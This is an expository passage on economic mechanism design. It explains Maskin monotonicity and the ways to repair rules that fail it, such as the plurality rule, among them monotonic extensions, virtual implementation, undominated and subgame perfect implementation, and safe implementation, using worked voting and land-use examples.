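But a simple mechanism, letting Ana choose among the three uses, works for all beliefs. If she needs parking, she picks the car park. If she doesn't, she picks the orchard when she thinks the ground is more likely wet and the playground when she thinks it is more likely dry. The one she picks is worth at least 0.5 to her, so in this case she never prefers the car park. The official therefore always gets an acceptable use.

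Ana's choice can thus depend on what she expects Ben to know, even when her need and the ground are the same. A correspondence permits this because it accepts both uses, whereas a function fixes one use for each combination of need and ground. Breaking the tie in advance would therefore remove the freedom that keeps Ana honest. The mechanism would fail if the car park were worth 0.6 to Ana, because she would choose it when she thought wet and dry equally likely. Even when it works, the mechanism does not fully implement the correspondence, because Ana never picks the playground when she is sure that the ground is wet.

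Bergemann and Morris prove that the equivalence holds in *separable* environments, where each agent cares about two parts of the outcome. One part is common to all agents, and the planner accepts only one choice of it at each state. The other concerns that agent alone, and the planner may accept several choices of it. This covers social choice functions, as well as a planner who has a single acceptable project at each state and may attach any payments to it, provided that how agents value money does not depend on the project.

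The reason is that the planner can combine separate payment schedules, one for each agent, into a single plan. Each agent's schedule is one that works when that agent is certain of the others' types. Combining them doesn't change anyone's incentives, because nobody cares about another agent's payments. The planner cannot do this in the example, because the choice between orchard and playground affects both Ana and Ben.

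If the payments must add up to zero, payments that work for each agent separately may not be possible together, because whatever one agent receives the others have to pay. Bergemann and Morris find that the equivalence fails in some of these budget-balanced environments. Balanced payments can still help in a particular case. If the utilities above are amounts of money, the official can always build the orchard when Ana needs no parking, and make Ana pay Ben 0.5 for a car park. If Ana doesn't need a space, claiming to need one on dry ground is then worth −0.1 to her, so she tells the truth. If she does need one, she still gains 0.5.

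Suppose a planner wants every ex post equilibrium to be acceptable and every function in her social choice set to occur. *Ex post implementation* shows that the set must also satisfy ex post monotonicity. In economic environments, this condition is sufficient if the functions are ex post incentive compatible. It neither implies Maskin monotonicity nor follows from it. A single-object auction in which each bidder's value depends on what the others know satisfies ex post but not Maskin monotonicity, and one Pareto correspondence satisfies Maskin but not ex post monotonicity.

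## What to do with a correspondence that fails

The plurality rule is a good test case for repairs because it fails all the conditions discussed so far. In the seven-voter example, a wins at θ with three first places. At θ′, a still has three first places but loses to b, because two voters who rank a last have moved b above c. A planner who wants the plurality winner must change something. She can offer the agents more options, accept more outcomes, settle for fewer, tolerate small errors, or assume more about how agents reason.

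### Adding outcomes that never occur

The planner can keep her rule and widen the mechanism's range, the set of outcomes it can produce. *Nash implementing social choice rules with restricted ranges* shows that Maskin's condition weakens as the range grows, even if the planner never wants the extra outcomes.

Suppose the planner can fine voters. The two voters whose preferences change have utilities of 2 for c, 1 for b and 0 for a at θ, and the utilities of b and c switch at θ′. Combining b with a fine of 1.5 gives them −0.5 at θ and 0.5 at θ′. They therefore rank this outcome below a at θ and above a at θ′, which is the reversal that the test requires. Nobody pays the fine in equilibrium.

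This works only if the voters' preferences don't weaken at the same time. If their utilities for c and b are 10 and 9 at θ but 1 and 2 at θ′, both outcomes lose value relative to a, and no fine creates a reversal. A planner who considers such states possible needs another remedy.

### Accepting more outcomes

The union of several Maskin monotonic rules is also monotonic, and so is their intersection if it is never empty, because each rule that accepts x keeps accepting it as long as x does not fall in anyone's ranking. The rule that accepts everything is monotonic, so every F lies inside at least one monotonic rule. The intersection of all the monotonic rules that contain F is the smallest of them, called the *minimal monotonic extension* F\*. Amorós (2008), in *Unequivocal Majority and Maskin-Monotonicity*, credits Sen (1995) with using F\* to measure how badly a rule fails monotonicity.

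F\* accepts x at state θ′ exactly when F accepts x at some state θ and x does not fall in anyone's ranking between θ and θ′. The equilibrium outcomes of any mechanism form a monotonic correspondence, so a mechanism that makes every F-optimal outcome an equilibrium outcome must also make every outcome in F\* one. The outcomes that F\* adds to F are therefore bad equilibrium outcomes that the planner cannot avoid if she wants to keep every F-optimal outcome.

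For the plurality rule with n voters, m outcomes and all strict rankings possible, F\* accepts exactly the outcomes that at least n/m voters rank first.

- Fewer first places are not enough. A plurality winner has at least the average number, n/m, and keeps them all if it falls for nobody.
- This many are enough. Suppose t voters rank x first at θ′, where t ≥ n/m. Take a state in which these voters have the same rankings, while the other n − t voters rank x last and spread their first places evenly over the other m − 1 outcomes. Since n − t ≤ (m − 1)t, none of those outcomes gets more than t first places, so x wins or ties. Between that state and θ′, x falls for nobody.

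With seven voters and three outcomes, an outcome needs three first places.

| | θ | θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| First places for a, b, c | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 4, 0 |
| Plurality rule | a | b |
| Minimal monotonic extension | a | a, b |

With four voters and three outcomes, an outcome needs at least two first places. The outcomes that have them are always exactly the plurality winners, so plurality rule is already monotonic. Doğan and Koray (2015), in *Maskin-monotonic scoring rules*, show that this is the only exception when there are at least three voters and three outcomes.

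The extension makes it harder for a popular outcome to win alone. With seven voters, a needs five first places to be sure of winning alone, because if it has four, another outcome may have three. Amorós's argument shows that no monotonic rule can always make an outcome with four first places the only accepted one.

1. The rule could then never accept x when four voters prefer the same outcome y to x. If those voters moved y to the top, x would not fall, so the rule would still have to accept x, although y should now be the only accepted outcome.
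2. Now let three voters rank the outcomes a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. Five voters prefer a to b, five prefer b to c, and four prefer c to a. The rule could not accept anything.

With n voters and m outcomes, the smallest number of first places that can guarantee sole acceptance under a monotonic rule is n minus the whole part of (n − 1)/m. With three or more outcomes, this is more than two thirds of the voters. The extension of the plurality rule reaches this minimum, so it accepts so many outcomes because of monotonicity rather than anything peculiar to plurality voting.

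Thomson (1999), in *Monotonic extensions on economic domains*, finds that some rules for dividing goods need very little enlargement, while others grow so much that they no longer serve their distributional purpose. The Walrasian correspondence has a modest extension, the constrained version described earlier. Solomon's rule is at the other extreme. Because of the failure described earlier, its extension accepts either woman in both states and rules out only cutting the baby in half.

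The planner could also look for a different rule that accepts larger sets of outcomes. Scoring rules award points for each place in a voter's ranking. Doğan and Koray show that a scoring rule can be monotonic only if there are more outcomes than voters, leaving aside the case of four voters and three outcomes. For three neighbours and four to six possible uses of the plot, the only monotonic scoring rule accepts every use that nobody ranks last. There is always at least one such use, because three neighbours have at most three last choices.

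Doğan and Koray implement this rule with short messages. Each neighbour lists two uses in order and names an integer. If all three put the same use first, the official builds it. If one dissents, the dissenter's integer determines whether the official builds the first or the second use on the next neighbour's list. If all three put different uses first, the neighbour who named the highest integer wins. To sustain agreement on a use that nobody ranks last, each neighbour lists second whatever the previous neighbour likes least, so a dissenter can get only the agreed use or their own last choice. If the agreed use is somebody's last choice, that person prefers the second use on the next neighbour's list and dissents.

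### Accepting fewer outcomes

A planner who accepts weak implementation can instead use the largest monotonic sub-correspondence of F, if one exists. In the seven-voter example the plurality rule has none, as shown earlier. Condorcet extensions also have none when all strict rankings are possible, because any sub-correspondence still selects the Condorcet winner, and no rule that does so is monotonic on that domain. If agents may be indifferent, the strong Pareto correspondence has none either, since Amorós proves that no monotonic rule always selects Pareto optimal outcomes on that domain.

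### Tolerating small errors

If the planner can accept a small probability of the wrong outcome, Maskin monotonicity is no longer an obstacle. A rule is *virtually implementable* if, for every ε > 0, some mechanism fully implements a rule that is within ε of it. When F accepts sure outcomes, the mechanism must have, for each x in F(θ), an equilibrium that leads to x with probability close to 1. Every equilibrium must also lead to a single member of F(θ) with probability close to 1, so an even draw from the set would not count. Matsushima (1988) developed this idea, and *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (Abreu and Sen, 1991) applied it to correspondences.

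Suppose that at θ the planner wants a lottery that gives a with probability 0.98, and b and c with probability 0.01 each. She lets voters ask her to move c's 0.01 to b. The two voters who change their minds dislike this exchange at θ but like it at θ′. The original lottery therefore falls relative to the new one in their rankings when the state changes from θ to θ′, although a itself does not fall relative to any other outcome. The same method works for any lottery that gives every outcome some probability. If an agent's ranking of any two outcomes changes, the planner can offer to shift a little probability from one to the other.

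Abreu and Sen show that, under mild restrictions on preferences, every correspondence is virtually implementable with at least three agents, but some rules for two agents are not. Unlike the lotteries used in virtual implementation, those in Bochet's mechanism never occur in equilibrium, so Maskin's condition is still necessary there.

Virtual implementation does not need integer games. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) shows that finite mechanisms can virtually implement every social choice function when there are three or more agents, and the result also holds for mixed equilibria. *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (Jain and Lombardi, 2023) extends the use of finite mechanisms to set-valued rules, under a restriction on preferences called quasi-transferability.

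The small probabilities cause two difficulties. A voter who objects to the lottery at θ′ gains only a hundredth of the difference between b and c, which may not be worth the trouble. The planner must also be willing to carry out outcomes that she rejects. In *Virtual Nash implementation with admissible support*, Bochet and Maniquet (2010) study the case where some outcomes are not allowed to occur in equilibrium, even with a small probability.

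The planner needs to tolerate an outcome that falls in some voters' rankings when the state changes, as the example with seven voters shows. Suppose that at θ she can accept a small chance of c but not of b. The lottery with 0.99 on a and 0.01 on c works, because at θ′ two voters want to exchange c for b. Now suppose she can accept a small chance of b but not of c. From θ to θ′, b rises in those voters' rankings and a stays last, so no lottery overtakes a mixture of a and b. An equilibrium that leads to this mixture at θ is therefore still an equilibrium at θ′, where she wants b almost for certain.

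### Assuming that agents avoid dominated messages

Suppose the planner asks every voter to compare b and c, but uses the answers only in circumstances that never arise in equilibrium. A false answer then leaves the voter no worse off in equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium does not rule it out. But it is dominated, because it is never better for the voter than the truth and sometimes worse. If voters avoid dominated messages, the planner can tell θ from θ′ without running the lottery.

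An *undominated Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent uses a dominated message. Palfrey and Srivastava showed in 1991 that, with at least three agents, almost any rule that satisfies no-veto power can be fully implemented in undominated Nash equilibrium. The plurality rule satisfies no-veto power, so it can be implemented exactly. These mechanisms often use infinite chains of messages, each dominated by the next, which Jackson's bounded mechanisms exclude.

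### Using several stages

A mechanism can also let agents move in turn and see earlier moves. In a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, the agents' plans form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they would not reach by following those plans. This excludes equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out.

Moore and Repullo opened this line of work in 1988, and Abreu and Sen found a necessary condition in 1990, which Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, restates. If F accepts x at θ but not at θ′, there must be a chain of outcomes x = d₀, d₁, …, d_{K+1} and agents h₀, …, h_K such that:

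- at θ, each agent h_k finds d_k at least as good as d_{k+1};
- at θ′, the last agent, h_K, prefers d_{K+1} to d_K;
- at θ′, d_k is never a favourite of agent h_k among the outcomes the mechanism can produce;
- if everyone except h_K ranks d_{K+1} first at θ′, then K = 0 or the last two agents in the chain are different.

If K = 0, the chain has one link and the first two requirements are Maskin's preference reversal. With a longer chain, the reversal can involve outcomes other than x.

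The chain describes what happens when the state changes from θ to θ′. The play that leads to x is no longer an equilibrium at θ′, so some agent h₀ wants to deviate. At θ, the same deviation would have led to some outcome d₁ that h₀ likes no better than x. If the play that leads to d₁ is still an equilibrium of the remaining game at θ′, then h₀ must prefer d₁ to x at θ′, and the chain ends. Otherwise some agent wants to deviate from that play, and the argument repeats from d₁. The chain must end because the game has finitely many stages.

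With three or more agents, the condition and no-veto power are together sufficient. If agents are never indifferent, Vartiainen shows that F only has to include any outcome that every agent ranks highest among those the mechanism can produce.

The two-agent compromise rule of Echenique and Núñez, which fails Maskin's test, is an example with a longer chain. Ana and Ben must place a bus stop on a street that runs from 0 to 1. Each values a spot by the share of the street that they like no better than that spot, and the rule accepts the spots that make the smaller of the two values as large as possible. Echenique and Núñez implement the rule with a game they call the *multimatum*.

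1. Ana offers a set of spots.
2. Ben picks one of them, which ends the game, or rejects the offer and proposes a set that is at least as large.
3. If Ben has rejected the offer, Ana picks a spot from his set.

Suppose Ana's favourite spot is 0 and Ben's is 1, and the rule accepts only 1/2. If Ana offers all the spots from 0 to s, Ben can take s, or he can reject the offer and propose the spots from 1 − s to 1, from which Ana would pick 1 − s. He takes s if it is at least 1/2, so Ana offers the spots from 0 to 1/2, and Ben takes 1/2. She can't do better with another offer, because Ben can always get a spot at 1/2 or beyond.

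Now suppose Ben's favourite is 1/2, so the rule accepts only 1/3. The old outcome, 1/2, has not fallen in either ranking, but Ana can now gain by offering two stretches, from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 1. Ben likes 0.4 best of these spots. If he rejects the offer, his own set must have a total length of at least 0.7, so it contains a spot no further along than 0.3, and Ana will pick one that Ben likes less than 0.4. He therefore takes 0.4, which Ana prefers to 1/2. If his favourite were still 1, he would take 1, so Ana would not make the offer.

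The chain goes from 1/2 to 1 and then to 0.4. Ana prefers 1/2 to 1, and Ben's preference between 1 and 0.4 reverses when the state changes. Ana can do even better with a slightly different offer, and in equilibrium the stop is at 1/3.

The rule can also accept several spots. If Ana wants the stop as far as possible from the middle of the street and Ben wants it as close as possible, the rule accepts 1/4 and 3/4. Ana offers every spot at least 1/4 from the middle. Ben likes 1/4 and 3/4 best among them, and either choice gives an equilibrium.

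In this example, neither agent cares which accepted spot they reach. This holds whenever, as Echenique and Núñez assume, neither agent is at a local optimum at an accepted spot. If a spot were worth more to Ben than to Ana, a small move in Ana's favour would raise the smaller worth, so the rule would not accept the original spot. Each accepted spot is therefore worth the same to Ana as to Ben, and this worth is the same for all accepted spots. Ana and Ben therefore can't disagree over which one to choose, and such disagreement is the usual problem with set-valued rules.

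The plurality rule cannot be implemented even with a multi-stage mechanism, because it fails a condition in Vartiainen (2006), *Subgame perfect implementation of voting rules via randomized mechanisms*. The paper covers mechanisms with lotteries and at least three voters with strict preferences. Suppose a rule accepts each outcome at some state and depends only on how voters rank the outcomes. It is then implementable exactly when, for every x that it accepts at θ but not at θ′, at least one voter does not rank x last at θ and does not rank it first at θ′. The planner can offer this voter a lottery that they would refuse at θ but might try at θ′. For the remaining stages, it is enough that some voter ranks some two outcomes differently at θ and θ′.

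In the seven-voter example, three voters rank a first at θ′ and the other four rank it last at θ, so no voter can start a chain. Vartiainen shows that no scoring rule passes for every number of voters, and that the Copeland and Kramer rules fail too.

The top cycle and plurality with a runoff both pass, as does any rule that always accepts the Condorcet winner and never accepts an outcome that half or more of the voters rank last. If such a rule accepts x at θ, more than half of the voters do not rank x last at θ. If all of these voters rank x first at θ′, then x is the Condorcet winner at θ′, so the rule still accepts it.

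### Slight doubts about the state

Undominated and subgame perfect implementation assume that agents are certain of the state. Suppose a rule accepts x at θ but not at θ′, although x has not fallen in anyone's ranking between the two states. Suppose also that a mechanism implements this rule in undominated Nash equilibrium, and that nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes.

1. At θ some undominated equilibrium m leads to x. It is still a Nash equilibrium at θ′, so the mechanism can exclude it there only if some agent's message has become dominated.
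2. At θ that message is not dominated, so the other agents could send messages against which it is strictly better than the one that dominates it at θ′.
3. Now suppose the agent believes that the state is θ′ but gives θ a tiny probability, and thinks that the others would know if it were θ. The others may follow m at θ′ and send the messages from step 2 at θ. Against this behaviour the agent's original message is strictly better, so it is no longer dominated.
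4. Since m is a Nash equilibrium at both states, it remains one when agents are slightly unsure which state they are in. The mechanism therefore has an undominated equilibrium that leads to x at θ′.

Chung and Ely proved in 2003 that, with strict preferences, only Maskin monotonic functions can still be implemented in undominated Nash equilibrium when agents may be slightly uncertain about preferences. This argument does not apply to virtual implementation, because the slightly random rule that the planner implements is itself Maskin monotonic.

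A similar problem affects mechanisms with stages, because agents may draw conclusions from surprising moves. Suppose Ben's favourite spot for the bus stop is 1 if a school will open there and 1/2 if it won't. Ana and Ben have both heard that it won't, but neither is completely sure. Ana offers the spots from 0 to 1/2, and Ben takes 1/2. If Ana unexpectedly offers the two stretches instead, he may conclude that she has learned the school will open, and take 1. Ana expects this and doesn't offer them, so the stop stays at 1/2 although the rule requires 1/3.

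Ben has no good reason to draw this conclusion, but the equilibrium concept allows it because he did not expect the offer in either case. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues proved in 2012 that if a mechanism with stages implements a non-monotonic rule, some arbitrarily small doubt about the state gives it such a bad equilibrium. The example depends on Ben being unsure of his own preferences, because Ana's offer can't change his mind if he knows that he wants the stop at 1/2.

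### Limiting the harm from mistakes

Most of these repairs depend on outcomes that the planner hopes will never occur, such as fines or an agent's last choice. If agents sometimes make mistakes, she may want to limit these outcomes too. She can do so with Gavan and Penta's acceptability correspondence A, which contains F and lists the tolerable outcomes at each state. *Safe implementation* requires the mechanism to fully implement F and to keep the outcome in A(θ) if up to k agents depart from an equilibrium at θ.

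This makes Maskin's test harder to pass, and also restricts A.

- If F accepts x at θ, and no member of A(θ) overtakes x for any agent between θ and θ′, then F must accept x at θ′.
- If this is true of every x in F(θ), then A(θ) must lie inside A(θ′).

The first condition is necessary because agents can object only by asking for outcomes that are tolerable at θ. The second is necessary if the planner has made A as strict as possible. If every equilibrium for θ is still an equilibrium at θ′, any outcome that a mistake can cause at θ can also occur at θ′, so that outcome must be tolerable at θ′.

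In one of Gavan and Penta's examples, a competition authority wants to open three national markets unless demand in one of them is low. To break up collusion when demand is high, it must threaten to let an indebted firm go bankrupt. If it cannot carry out this threat when demand is low, it must also keep the status quo when demand is high.

The strictest choice is A = F, where even mistakes must lead to accepted outcomes. A social choice function can meet this requirement only if it is constant, since nobody could change the outcome. A correspondence need not be constant, because each accepted outcome can help eliminate another. Gavan and Penta give an example with four agents and a rule that accepts any outcome that at least half of them rank first.

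| | State L | State R |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2's ranking | a, b, c | c, b, a |
| Agents 3 and 4's ranking | b, c, a | a, c, b |
| Accepted and tolerable | a, b | a, c |

When the state changes from L to R, the planner must drop b. Agents 3 and 4 now prefer a to b, and they can ask for a because she also accepts it at L. When the state changes from R to L, agents 1 and 2 can replace c with a in the same way. The rule therefore still works if any one agent makes a mistake. This is possible only because the planner accepts two outcomes at each state. If she accepted only one outcome at some state, the first condition would force her to accept it at every state.

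Gavan and Penta prove that, with three or more agents, safe implementation is possible against mistakes by fewer than half of them under two further conditions. One is a stricter version of no-veto power. The other strengthens the second condition above, so that A(θ) must lie inside A(θ′) if even one member of F(θ) keeps its standing among the tolerable outcomes. This strengthening makes no difference for functions, but for correspondences it leaves a gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions.

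The official may be unable to guarantee even that no neighbour ever gets their last choice, including after a mistake. With three neighbours, three uses and all strict rankings possible, each use may be somebody's last choice, which leaves no tolerable use. With a fourth use, at least one is always tolerable, but the guarantee is still impossible for the rule that accepts every use nobody ranks last. If the three neighbours have different last choices, only one use is tolerable, and the official would have to accept it at every state, including those where somebody ranks it last. Any mechanism for that rule therefore has to threaten dissenters with their last choice.
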